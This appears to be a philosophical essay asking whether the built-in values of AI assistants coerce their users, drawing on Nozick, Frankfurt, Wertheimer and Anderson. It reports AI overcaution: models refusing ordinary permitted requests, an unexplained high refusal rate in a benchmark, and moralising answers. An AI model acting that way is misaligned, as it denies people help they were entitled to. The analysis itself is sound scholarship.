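# Do the Default Values of Widely Used AI Models Coerce Their Users?

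## The charge that built-in values coerce users

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, programs that produce text in reply to what a person types. Every such model already has values when its developer releases it. These built-in values are dispositions to judge some things as better than others, and they show in what the model refuses to do, how it treats contested questions such as abortion or taxation, and what it recommends when people ask for advice.

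Some critics say that a company coerces people when it ships one set of values to hundreds of millions of them. Coercion, in the narrow sense at issue, means using threats or force to make someone act, leaving them no reasonable alternative, though theories differ on the details. Defenders of the companies answer that a model only influences its users, and that anyone who dislikes its values can switch to a rival or download a model and run it themselves. Whether the charge holds depends largely on which values the critic means, because values get into a model by several routes and users can change only some of them.

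### How values get into a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer trains the model to predict how passages of text continue, using a very large body of writing. That writing is full of judgements about what is normal, admirable or shameful, and the model learns patterns of judgement along with grammar and facts. A laboratory's choice of data may therefore alter its model's output, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Interpreting Claude’s Constitution*. In the January 2024 article *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold*, Axios likewise traced a model's point of view to this data and to whatever its developer did to offset the biases in it.

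Preference training comes next. The model produces candidate answers, raters mark them as more or less desirable, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The raters can be people or models that apply written principles. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, relies partly on the second approach. The model drafts a response, criticises the draft against a principle and revises it (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's 2023 list of principles drew on both the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, which gives some idea of how much discretion a developer has at this stage.

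The larger developers now publish rulebooks that state the behaviour this training is meant to produce. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly since. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rulebook as an interface, not an implementation: it sets out the behaviour OpenAI wants, usually zero to three months ahead of what its models do, and training has to close the gap. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes.

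Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which applies to its general-purpose models but does not fully fit some specialised ones. Amanda Askell is its primary author and Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of it, with help from many other people and, according to the acknowledgements, several Claude models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, to generate synthetic examples and to rank responses. The public learned of the text before Anthropic published it, when a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its own values late in 2025. The account was nowhere in the model's instructions, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had trained the model on it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes these events and puts the official version at over 35,000 tokens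 (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The last route, the system prompt, requires no training. It is a set of instructions that the company running the service can add before a conversation begins, and the model gives them more authority than anything the user types. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that on January 22, 2026, the company rewrote such a prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can add instructions too. OpenAI calls such a business a "developer", a word that would ordinarily mean OpenAI itself. Users often see none of this text, so they may be unable to tell whether an answer reflects the model's training, OpenAI's instructions or those of the business whose chatbot they are using.

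### Fixed rules, adjustable defaults and tacit leanings

A fixed rule is a built-in value that the user cannot switch off. The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks every instruction by authority. "Root" rules rank highest, and no instruction can override them. "System" rules, which only OpenAI can change, rank second, followed by businesses' instructions, users' instructions, and "guidelines", which even implicit cues from context can override. Root and system rules are therefore fixed for users. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026 and mentioned no change to the ranking in its notes on those revisions.

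OpenAI's root rule against hateful content is an example. If a user asks for an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn, "fun and active", with no white people, the model should write the advertisement but leave out the exclusion, whatever the user says next. If the same user asks for no parents, the model should comply. Most people will probably find this distinction sensible, but OpenAI drew it and the user cannot change it. Anthropic also has fixed rules, which it calls hard constraints; one is that Claude must never give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Anthropic keeps such rules for especially high-stakes conduct. Elsewhere it prefers to explain its reasons and let the model apply them, because it thinks rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw. That makes it harder for people to look up in advance what Claude will do.

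A fixed rule can still change over time. The October 2025 text barred explicit erotica at the system level, so users could not lift the rule in a conversation. But in the same passage, OpenAI said it was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings because many users had asked for a "grown-up mode".

An adjustable default applies unless the user, or the business deploying the model, asks for something else. The most important one in OpenAI's rulebook is objectivity. Someone who asks whether the state should raise taxes on the wealthy should get the main arguments on both sides. But someone who asks for the case for a three-storey limit on city buildings should get a well-argued case for it, and the same goes for most positions on a spectrum of opinion. As an exception to the default, a model asked whether genocide or slavery is justified should say plainly that they are wrong.

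OpenAI lets a business adjust this default too, and here the user's position is weaker. In one of the document's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model flatly says no and gives reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know that anyone has changed the default. It generally allows this, although its usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI says it will not let third parties introduce biases that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

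Tacit leanings are the hardest kind to pin down. They are tilts in a model's answers that no published rule states and that users may not notice. OpenAI openly acknowledges several ways a model can depart from its published rules. Training can lag behind a revision or mistakenly teach something that conflicts with the text, and it can never cover every situation that arises in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when circumstances change. One of OpenAI's own examples of a bad answer shows what a leaning can look like. Asked whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, a model replies that adoption is often considered the better choice and lists ethical, environmental and social reasons. OpenAI marks the reply as a violation because its moralising tone might alienate people with valid reasons for going to a breeder,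 even though it isn't a refusal or obviously false. A reader who had never thought about breeders might take it for neutral information.

### Values in ordinary use

*Values in the Wild* gives the most detailed count of the values a model expresses in everyday conversation, but it covers Claude 3 and 3.5, which are now well out of date. Huang, Durmus and colleagues randomly sampled 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025. A language model selected the 308,210 (44 per cent) in which the reply called for interpretation more than facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values in Claude's replies, counting as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence the answer. For example, if a user complained of a mismatched role at work and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".

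This produced 3,307 distinct values, and only 1.4 per cent of the conversations contained none. The first number is less dramatic than it sounds, because it counts labels, and three quarters of them turned up less than 0.04 per cent of the time. The most common were "helpfulness" (in 23.4 per cent of conversations), "professionalism" and "transparency", which few people would call an ideology. Claude also labelled its own responses, which Huang and colleagues concede may have inflated the helpful-sounding values, though human reviewers who checked a sample accepted 98.8 per cent of the labels.

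Claude's response to users' own values is more telling for the charge of coercion. It supported those values, strongly or mildly, in 42.7 per cent of conversations and resisted them in 5.4 per cent. The latter figure includes the 3.0 per cent of conversations in which Claude resisted strongly, sometimes by refusing outright. Claude mostly resisted strongly when a request probably broke Anthropic's usage policy, such as a request for hacking techniques. In another 6.6 per cent of conversations, Claude "reframed" what the user said: it acknowledged the concern and suggested another way of looking at it, typically when people wrote about their mental health or relationships.

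Claude tended to state its values openly when it resisted or reframed, and to leave them implicit in supportive exchanges. Users therefore see a model's values most clearly in refusals, which they encounter least often. When users asked for relationship advice, Claude brought up "healthy boundaries" disproportionately often. The broad aims that guided its training (be helpful, honest and harmless) do not require a model to bring up boundaries when a family quarrels, so this looks like an unstated leaning. We cannot tell from a count of labels whether it changed what anyone did afterwards.

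### Who complains, and of what

Complaints about built-in values do not all allege the same wrong. A charge of bias is that a model treats some people or views worse than others. A charge of imposition, which the researchers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling discuss as "value imposition", is that somebody decides for others which values they will live with. Coercion is a separate charge from both. A newspaper can be biased without coercing anyone, because nobody has to read it, and a perfectly even-handed model could still be an imposition on people who had no say in it.

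Critics on the American right mostly complain of bias. By January 2024, developers who tried to stop their models from producing racist or anti-gay material were facing complaints that the results were "too woke", Axios reported, and Elon Musk's company xAI was offering Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. In January 2026, Musk replied "True" to a post on X which claimed that ChatGPT had convinced users to vote for Kamala Harris during the 2024 election and had refused to do the same for Donald Trump. The post called for an investigation into election interference, but it alleged bias and improper influence on voters rather than coercion.

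The evidence for it was weak. Livemint, which covered the exchange, had not verified the screenshot, and another user who tried a similar prompt for Trump got an answer. Musk was also not a neutral witness, since he owned a competing chatbot and was seeking up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft in court. If the screenshot was accurate, the refusal would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's current default of arguing for any side on request.

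Digital-rights advocates worry instead about secrecy and lack of consultation. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Axios that the public cannot see many of the decisions AI companies make, how they reached them or whom they consulted. Her complaint is closer to imposition than to bias, because it would stand even if she liked every value the companies had chosen. Publication of the rulebooks has since answered part of it.

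An anonymous AI pioneer told the same outlet at Davos that no earlier technology platform had come "embedded with values and biases", and that countries were beginning to notice. The international worry behind the remark is closer to imposition than to bias, namely that a company in one country decides how people in another will hear about women's rights or their own government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly conceded the point when he said that OpenAI would be open to adjusting answers for different countries. That would give some of the choice to governments, which is not obviously the same as giving it to users. The Pentagon's complaint about Claude differs from both because it comes from an institutional customer.

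None of these speakers says that anyone has been coerced. Coercion is a stronger charge than any they make, and it needs a separate argument.

### The argument in four premises

The charge can take this form:

1. The developer sets values that the user cannot change.
2. These values close off, worsen or steer the user's choices.
3. The user has no reasonable alternative to the model.
4. Whoever does this to another coerces them.

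So shipping the model coerces its users.

The first premise requires a disposition that comes from the developer and that users cannot remove with any setting or instruction available to them. Fixed rules are the obvious candidates. If a default is adjustable, the critic has to add a further claim, perhaps that users do not know they can change it, or that a business has overridden it and its instructions take priority over theirs. It is less clear that a developer "sets" a model's tacit leanings. If a leaning came from the pretraining text and nobody at the company intended it, the critic must maintain that a developer sets whatever it ships.

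The second premise contains three claims, each of which needs different evidence. To show that a value closes off a choice, the critic has to name something the user could otherwise have done. "Worsen" requires a baseline for comparison, and the critic has to say which baseline counts and why. A person whose request Claude refuses is worse off than they would be with a more compliant Claude, but no worse off than they would be if Claude did not exist. "Steer" is an empirical claim about what people come to believe or do after talking to a model, so it needs experiments or field data.

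The third premise depends partly on facts about the market, such as which rivals exist and what a user loses by moving to them, and partly on a standard for what makes an alternative reasonable. It may be true for some users and not others. A programmer who can run a model on her own computer is in a different position from a pupil whose school has picked one for him. The critic also has to decide whether the user needs an alternative to the model or to the value, because changing services does not get a request met if every rival refuses it.

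The fourth premise requires a definition of coercion that the first three conditions are enough to meet. Such a definition is hard to defend because none of those conditions involves a threat. A critic can try to show that the refusal itself contains a threat, or can defend a wider definition and explain why what it covers deserves the condemnation that usually goes with the word "coercion".

The premises also have to be true of the same value and the same user. Claude's rule on bioweapons easily fits the first premise, but few people would object to what it rules out. A leaning towards shelter dogs might well steer someone, but that person can ask for the case for breeders and get it. If the critic uses refusals to support the first premise and leanings to support the second, the argument has not identified any one thing the developer does to anyone that meets both conditions. The conclusion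 also refers to "its users" without qualification, so a critic who can establish the third premise only for some users has shown, at most, that the developer coerces those users.

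## What counts as coercion

Whether the fourth premise is true depends on what it takes to coerce someone. Hobbes and Kant both used the idea of coercion to explain why people need a state, but Kant said little about what he meant by the word. Philosophers generally took its meaning for granted until Robert Nozick published an article called "Coercion" in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick's article has influenced almost every analytic discussion of the subject since.

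### Nozick's six conditions

Nozick wanted to say exactly when one person, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing some action A. In the encyclopedia's slightly simplified version of his answer, P does so if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing to do A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim is that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
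4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly in order to make that consequence less likely.

An armed robber who says "your money or your life" to a passerby meets all six conditions. He wants to stop her from keeping her wallet. He tells her he will shoot if she keeps it, and she believes him because she can see the gun. She hands it over at least partly because she fears being shot.

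On Nozick's view, coercion has to succeed. If a robber demands a woman's wallet at gunpoint and she runs off with it, he has only attempted coercion. Most theorists agree with Nozick, but others, including Grant Lamond, regard coercion as a technique for controlling people, which someone can use without succeeding. The victim's reason for complying matters too. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener describes a victim who isn't coerced because she thinks the gun is fake and gives the robber the money out of pity.

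Nozick arrived at his conditions for coercion by testing simpler ones against difficult examples. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his article, reconstructs several of these examples, including one that helps show what a threat is. An employer tells his workers that he will close the business if they vote for a union. If he would rather stay open, and has decided to close only to deter a vote for the union, he is threatening them. If he would close in any case and is just informing them, he is warning them, although they hear the same words and face the same loss. The first announcement is a threat because he attaches the bad consequence to their vote partly because it will make that vote worse for them. It is disputed whether he is making a threat if he would close anyway but announces it in the hope of swaying the vote.

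In the other example, a man says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off," and the other person falls silent. Nozick denies that this is coercion, because talking to someone who cannot hear would be pointless but would leave the other person no worse off than keeping quiet. Nozick therefore added that Q must stand to end up worse off, which brings the handout's fuller list to seven conditions.

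### Threats, offers and the need for a baseline

Suppose a travel salesman tells a customer that she will get a holiday only if she pays for it, and she pays. He doesn't want her to keep her money, and he tells her that he will withhold the holiday if she does. She believes him, and she pays partly so that he won't withhold it. Read literally, the six conditions fit the salesman about as well as they fit the robber, but a definition of coercion should distinguish between them.

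A conditional threat and an ordinary sale both have the form "P will bring about consequence C if and only if Q does A". "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company that sells a life-saving drug. The usual distinction is that a threat proposes to make its recipient worse off than she would otherwise have been, while an offer does not. But "otherwise" could refer to several situations, so a theorist has to specify which one is the baseline for the comparison.

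In any such proposal, P states what P will do if Q complies and what P will do if Q refuses. We compare the outcome Q likes less with the baseline. In the robbery, the outcome the passerby likes less is that she keeps her wallet and the robber shoots her. People normally keep their wallets without anyone shooting them, so this outcome is worse than the baseline and the robber is making a threat. In the travel agency, the outcome the customer likes less is that she keeps her money and gets no holiday. Strangers don't normally give away holidays, so this outcome is no worse than the baseline and the salesman is making an offer. Most theorists hold that only threats coerce, although a minority, including Zimmerman (1981) in *Coercive Wage Offers*, argue that some offers do.

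Some proposals combine an offer with a threat, as when someone promises a reward for compliance and a beating for refusal. Philosophers call these "throffers". Under this method they count as threats, because the beating is the outcome Q likes less.

How badly someone wants something doesn't affect the comparison. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, the philosopher Scott Anderson imagines a buyer whose life will be incomplete without a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty*. The owner can refuse to sell it for less than an exorbitant price. The buyer may find it very hard to say no, but she didn't have the book before he named his price, so she loses nothing by walking away.

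### The slave case

Nozick described his baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". All three adjectives are ambiguous. "Expected", for example, can mean what we predict people will do or what we think they ought to do, as when a teacher says she expects pupils to be honest. The ambiguity doesn't matter in the robbery case, since people rarely shoot strangers for their wallets and also ought not to. In Nozick's best-known example, however, the two meanings give different baselines.

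Suppose a slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave has done. One day he says that he will not beat him tomorrow if and only if the slave now performs some task. On the usual baseline, which is what normally happens, refusing and being beaten leaves the slave no worse off, since he is beaten every day. The owner has therefore made him an offer. On a moralized baseline, which is how people ought to treat him, the slave would not be beaten or owned at all. Refusing and being beaten leaves him far worse off than that, so the owner has made a threat.

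Most of us would say that a slave who does the task to escape a beating is coerced. So using whatever normally happens as the baseline gives the wrong answer here, because anyone who mistreats another person for long enough lowers the standard by which we judge his next proposal.

The moralized baseline doesn't always give the answer Nozick wants. In another of his examples, which Zimmerman also discusses, a drug supplier regularly sells an addict his dose for $20. One day he says he will sell it only if the addict also does something disagreeable. If the supplier morally ought not to supply drugs at all, an addict who refuses and gets nothing is no worse off than he ought to be, so by this baseline the supplier has made an offer. Nozick thinks it is a threat, because the addict is worse off than he would have been on any other day.

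When the baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the moralized baseline applies to him. The addict would rather have his usual dose for $20, so the usual baseline applies to him. This gives Nozick the verdict he wants in both cases, but it isn't obvious why preferences should matter only when the baselines conflict. Michael Gorr concluded that they should determine the baseline in every case. That has strange results. Most people would prefer free electricity, so a power company that warned customers it would cut them off for not paying would be making a coercive threat.

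Some readers will also doubt Nozick's verdict on the supplier. According to the course handout, it is more natural to say that the supplier has changed the terms of his offer, much like a shop that raises the price of bread after keeping it the same for a year. We may resent the increase, but the shopkeeper hasn't threatened us.

### What would have happened without the proposer

Harry Frankfurt objected that Nozick's usual baseline wrongly counts a merchant who raises his prices as threatening his customers, because he leaves them worse off than they normally are. According to a second course handout, *Coercion* (2026), Frankfurt instead compares the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. The robber is making a threat because the passerby would otherwise have kept both her wallet and her life. The merchant is only making a poorer offer than before, since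 without him the customers could not have bought from him at any price. Zimmerman adds that the customers' other options matter. If they can buy the same thing for less from another seller, the merchant's price is just unattractive.

Frankfurt's comparison is less decisive in the slave case, because we have to choose how much of the owner's conduct to remove. If we remove only the proposal, the slave gets his usual beating, so the proposal looks like an offer. If we remove the owner from the slave's life altogether, there is no beating, so the proposal is a threat. The second reading gives the better answer, but the instruction to imagine the proposer absent is not enough to justify choosing it.

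Frankfurt also thought that a refusal to provide a benefit can be a threat. This happens when the proposer has the recipient "in his power", meaning that she cannot readily get the benefit from anyone else, she needs it to prevent a serious decline in her welfare, and he demands something unfair or improper in return. A supplier who will give a dependent addict drugs only if the addict beats somebody up meets all three conditions. The comparison with non-intervention could not produce that verdict by itself, because if the supplier had never intervened, the addict would have had no drugs from him anyway. The proposal is a threat because the supplier's demand is improper, so the verdict depends on a moral judgment.

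Zimmerman accordingly reads Frankfurt's account as even more moralized than Nozick's, and he thinks an example from Daniel Lyons refutes it. A donor who has given money to a college for years now says he will stop unless it admits more women. He was never obliged to give anything, and we may suppose that justice favours his demand, so he wrongs nobody. Zimmerman nevertheless considers the threat coercive. Not everyone will share that intuition, but anyone who does must reject the idea that coercion always involves a wrong to its victim.

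The requirement that the benefit be unavailable elsewhere also means that a person with an easy way out isn't in someone else's power. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a robber demands a man's money or his life, but the man is wearing magic seven-league boots that will carry him away at once and without effort. The man isn't in the robber's power, even though the robber has a real gun and means to use it. Because the man can escape without giving anything up, the example doesn't settle whether a victim who would have to give something up to escape is in the robber's power.

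Frankfurt held that a threat coerces only when it arouses a desire that the victim cannot resist and does not want to be moved by. For example, someone with a pathological terror of bees might do anything to avoid a sting, even while recognising that it would be more reasonable to put up with it. Surprisingly, this means that an armed robber does not coerce a calm victim who weighs up her options and hands over her wallet because that is the sensible thing to do. Frankfurt said that such a person acts under duress, but has made a choice and remains responsible for it. On his view, offers can also coerce, because a man who despises his own craving for fame may be unable to turn fame down. Few philosophers have followed Frankfurt in making an overpowering desire necessary for coercion.

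### Wertheimer's test and the police officer

Most later writers start from Alan Wertheimer's account in his 1987 book *Coercion*. He developed it by studying how American courts and the wider common-law tradition handle contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to searches, where judges have to decide whether pressure excuses someone or cancels an agreement. Under his test, a proposal coerces someone if it threatens to make them worse off than they ought to be and leaves them no reasonable choice but to give in. Wertheimer often understands the first condition as a threat to violate the person's rights.

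The robber and the slave owner pass both parts of the test. The salesman fails the first, because nobody has a right to a free holiday. Two examples from Kiener show why many people find a moralized test attractive. An employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" coerces his employee, but one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" does not, although both threaten the same consequence. The difference is that the first employer has no right to make her job depend on sex.

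The requirement that there be no reasonable choice excludes threats that are wrongful but trivial. How much pressure is enough also depends on what is demanded. A threatened beating may leave a man no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, yet we would not say that it left him no reasonable choice but to commit murder. Zimmerman's own account replaces this judgement with a threshold of harm, but he admits that he cannot say exactly where the threshold lies. "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" clearly falls below it. He is unsure about a man who threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer unless he is given $199, and he doubts that a precise answer exists.

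Blackmail is harder for Wertheimer's test. Suppose someone threatens to report another person's crime to the police unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate, and the criminal has no right to anyone's silence, so the report would not leave him worse off than he ought to be. Some defenders of moralized theories respond by adding that a proposal is also illegitimate if it ties a legitimate act to an unrelated demand. That seems right about blackmail, but it means we have to make another moral judgement before we can say whether one person has coerced another.

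Zimmerman thinks that this dependence on prior moral judgements is a mistake. He starts from an old argument about whether employers coerce workers who must either take a bad job or starve. Socialists and free-market liberals have both assumed that a coercive wage bargain would count against capitalism. But if coercion requires a prior wrong, we must know whether capitalism is just before we can say whether the bargain is coercive, and by then the question of coercion hardly matters. Zimmerman holds that coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, and that we can explain the loss of freedom without deciding who had a right to what. The robber's victim does what she most wants under the circumstances, which is to save her life, but the robber frustrates her desire not to have to choose between her life and her money.

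Defenders of moralized accounts can reply that these accounts better explain why coercion matters in practice. Coercion invalidates a patient's consent to an operation, and we blame a driver less for damaging a car if someone coerced him into it. According to Kiener, opponents of moralized accounts often concede that their own accounts cannot directly explain either effect and may need a value judgement to do so. Both sides therefore need moral judgements, but they disagree about whether these belong in the definition of coercion or in the account of its effects.

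The most familiar objection to moralized accounts concerns law enforcement. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing the gunman, and so does a state that threatens thieves with prison. But if the law is just and the punishment fair, a thief who goes to prison is no worse off than he ought to be. Wertheimer's test then appears to imply that the state isn't coercing him. William Edmundson accepts this and argues that just laws, properly enforced, are not coercive. Most political philosophers find that very hard to believe, because they regard the state as the clearest example of a coercer.

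Wertheimer and others reply that coercion can be justified. For this to make sense, the test must be whether the threatened act is of a kind that normally wrongs people and so needs a special reason, not whether carrying out the threat would be wrong all things considered. Jailing someone is an act of this kind, unlike paying someone a reward. The officer and the state are therefore coercing people, but with good enough reason.

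I find this is the best reply available to a moralized account, but it does not remove the whole worry.

The encyclopedia points out that a state may use the same tools for law enforcement and for forced migrations, depending only on what its leader or parliament decides. This is a reason to have a word for the technique itself, which we can apply before judging whether a particular use of it was just.

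### Anderson on power and enforcement

In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) argues that Nozick, Frankfurt, Wertheimer and most of their successors share a "pressure" approach. They start with a person who feels pushed to do something she doesn't want to do, and then try to work out which kinds of push count as coercion. Anderson wants to return to an older "enforcement" approach, which starts with the powerful agent. On this approach, one agent coerces another by creating or exploiting a large difference in power between them and using it to constrain what the other can do, typically through force, violence or threats of either.

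Anderson therefore counts direct force as coercion, and police officers who handcuff a man and lock him in a cell are a central example. On Nozick's account they aren't coercing him, because he doesn't choose to do anything in response to a threat. Anderson thinks it is artificial to separate force from threats, since guards keep prisoners inside with both walls and penalties for trying to escape. The encyclopedia gives the similar example of a bouncer who can carry a customer out of a bar whether she likes it or not. If he threatens to do so and she walks out, her leaving is hardly more voluntary than if he had carried her.

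Anderson can identify coercion without a baseline or a judgement about who is in the right. The robber and the police officer both coerce people, and we can ask afterwards whether either was justified. He can also identify coercion without finding a particular action that the victim gave up. A criminal law backed by police and prisons shapes how a whole population behaves, including people who have never thought of stealing anything.

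He also claims that the pressure approach works only because of an unstated assumption that the coercer has the kind of power he describes. In his earlier article he points out that a child with a water pistol could meet all of Nozick's conditions for a coercer. The child can make a threat, intend it to change what someone does and believe that it will, but has no power to hurt anyone. Even a robber with an imitation gun depends on real power, since his victim gives in because of what other people have done with real guns.

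Anderson's approach is convincing about robbers and states but less convincing about blackmailers, who may need only a secret and a willingness to tell it. He accepts that his approach excludes some forms of pressure because they do not arise from a significant difference in power. Pressure theorists routinely call it coercive when a dry cleaner refuses to return a customer's laundry unless she pays an unjust extra $10, but this looks very unlike the use of force. Offers in general do not draw on the power to disable or constrain people either, though Anderson leaves open that some might. The encyclopedia mentions a church that threatens sinners with damnation. The church cannot coerce its members in the usual political sense, however frightened they are, because it has no means of enforcing what it says.

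The enforcement approach and the pressure approach both treat coercion as something an agent does intentionally. Anderson sets aside theories, such as those that draw on Michel Foucault, in which coercion is a feature of the social order and need not be anyone's act. Kiener reports that almost all theorists count only the acts of a person or group as coercion, not mere circumstances.

### The everyday sense of the word

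In ordinary speech, people use "coercion" much more broadly. They apply it to the need to fit in with friends or placate parents, advertising, upbringing, and having to take part in a capitalist economy. Mill wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion". The encyclopedia stipulates a narrower meaning that excludes most of these uses, along with disapproval, wheedling and emotional manipulation.

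Some recent scholars have moved partway back towards the everyday sense. Kiener describes an experiment in El Paso in which researchers put mirrors in shopping carts to make people more conscious of themselves and their weight while they bought food. The philosopher B. Caloia argues that the mirrors could shame obese shoppers badly enough to become coercive. Others say the same of a family's expectations of someone whose relative urgently needs a kidney. These cases at least involve a definite burden that someone imposes on a person for choosing one way rather than another, which makes them closer to threats than most advertising is.

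If we stretch "coercion" to cover advertising in general, the word loses several of its uses. We normally think that a contract doesn't bind someone who was coerced into signing it. If advertisements coerced people, anyone who bought a car after seeing an advertisement could return it on the same grounds as someone who had signed at gunpoint. We also think that people who coerce others owe them a special justification. That demand would mean very little if it applied to everyone who disapproved of a friend's choices. And we could no longer use the word to distinguish the robber from the salesman, the distinction that prompted the search for a definition.

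The word "coercion" may have more than one correct use. Kiener warns that what counts as coercion in one context may not count in another. A threat to break a man's windows unless he kills someone may wrongfully interfere with him, but it won't excuse the killing. Garnett goes further in *Coercion*, arguing that the word expresses two overlapping concepts, one for a type of moral wrong and the other for a type of moral bad. A critic could therefore use "coercion" in a wider sense, to say that a situation is bad for the people in it without accusing anyone of wronging them.

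But the critic has to use "coercion" in the same sense throughout. In the everyday sense, the fourth premise is easy to accept, because steering someone's choices and leaving her no reasonable alternative puts pressure on her. The conclusion is then a mild one. In the narrower senses, the conclusion would be a serious accusation, but the critic would first have to show what is still missing from the argument, which is a threat or, on Anderson's account, the use of enforceable power.

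| Account | What coercion requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | A credible threat, meant to prevent an action, to which the recipient gives in at least partly to avoid the consequence | Offers, warnings, failed threats and direct force |
| Frankfurt | A threat, or occasionally an offer, that arouses a desire the victim cannot resist and does not want to be moved by | Price rises that are merely poor offers; threats that people give in to because it is sensible |
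| Wertheimer | A threat to leave someone worse off than they ought to be, with no reasonable choice but to give in | Proposals that respect the recipient's rights; trivial threats |
| Anderson | The use of superior power to constrain what someone can do, typically by force or the threat of it | Pressure that does not rest on such power, including most offers |
| Everyday use | Strong pressure of almost any kind | Very little |

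## Whether a model's refusals and rules fit the definitions of coercion

Every account of coercion, apart from the everyday sense of the word, requires the coercer to do something fairly definite, such as make a threat or use superior power to hold someone back. To apply these accounts to an AI model, we first have to identify who is proposing what to whom, and sometimes nobody is proposing anything. The same rule can lead the same model to refuse a request, add a lecture to an answer or withhold a file, but these acts call for different verdicts.

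### A refused request

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to buy a steak, and it declines because its developer trained it not to help people buy meat. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) use a similar example in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* to ask whether a developer can coerce people through the values it builds into a model. They treat the developer as the possible coercer and the model as only the means. They argue that if an abusive partner can coerce someone by limiting what she can do with her bank account, a developer might coerce her by limiting what she can do with an AI.

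Steingrüber and Baum define coercive power as the ability to restrict other people's freedom to act as they desire. A refusal can do that, but it fails Nozick's test because the developer has not attached any consequence to buying steak. The woman can go to a butcher and nothing will happen to her. If she has pasta instead, she does so because getting the steak became a nuisance, not because she fears something the developer threatened to do.

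Garnett gives another reason not to equate coercion with a loss of options. He imagines a prisoner who is terrified of life outside. During a riot, another inmate threatens to beat her up unless she escapes, so she does. She now has far more options, yet the inmate has plainly coerced her. And a fallen tree can take options away without coercing anyone. Garnett thinks coercion is bad because it subjects one person to another's will. A customer who buys her steak elsewhere has not submitted to the developer's will.

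Some refusals may not reflect anybody's will. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes tests in which models chose between a sure option and a gamble. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that the researchers left it out of their analysis. On a task about autonomy, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option came first. The safety filter's refusals included no explanation. This is an extreme result from an artificial test. But a user who got such a refusal would not know what the developer wanted from her, so it would be odd to say the developer had threatened her.

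Other refusals are conditional. The assistant might say it will place the woman's weekly grocery order if and only if she takes the steak off it. This proposal has the same form as the robber's and the salesman's, so we have to compare the outcome she likes less, in which the assistant orders nothing, with a baseline. There are at least four possible baselines.

### Four baselines for the same refusal

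The first baseline is a world without the developer or its product, where the woman would do her own shopping. She can still do that, so by Frankfurt's comparison the developer has made her an offer.

This result depends on what else the product has changed. If the butcher has closed because everyone in her town now shops through the assistant, she could have bought her steak had the assistant never existed. Zimmerman's work suggests a stricter test. In his example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer offers a destitute islander a job at very low pay while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. Zimmerman counts the offer as coercive because the islander would be better off without the employer's interference. A developer would resemble this employer if it actively kept its users from reaching other shops or assistants. Even then, the encyclopedia suggests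 that the coercion seems to lie more in keeping people on the island than in offering them the job.

The second baseline is the product as the developer advertised it. If the woman paid for an assistant that would "order anything your supermarket sells", the refusal leaves her worse off than the advertisement led her to expect, and she may well deserve a refund. But if the developer's published rules said that the assistant would not buy meat, she got what the developer described. Some refusals are unintended. In an announcement about its older models, OpenAI (2026) listed "unnecessary refusals" among the things users had told it to improve. Such a refusal is a defect, and selling a defective product does not coerce the buyer.

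The third baseline is last month's version of the assistant. If the assistant bought steak in May and stopped in June, the June proposal leaves the woman worse off than she normally is, so it is a threat by Nozick's usual baseline. Frankfurt would say that the developer is now making a worse offer, like a merchant who raises his prices. Under this baseline, a developer that had been generous and then became slightly stricter could threaten her in this way, but one whose assistant had never bought meat for anyone could not, however unreasonable its rule. The slave case has already shown why past treatment is a poor baseline.

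The fourth baseline is what the developer morally owes the woman. Garnett illustrates it with two pharmacists, an example that goes back to Wertheimer. A private pharmacist will sell a patient urgently needed medicine for $50, which is a fair price. A publicly funded pharmacist, who is supposed to dispense it free, demands a $50 kickback. Both will withhold the medicine unless the patient pays. Only the second seems to coerce the patient, because the patient already had a right to get the medicine from that pharmacist for free.

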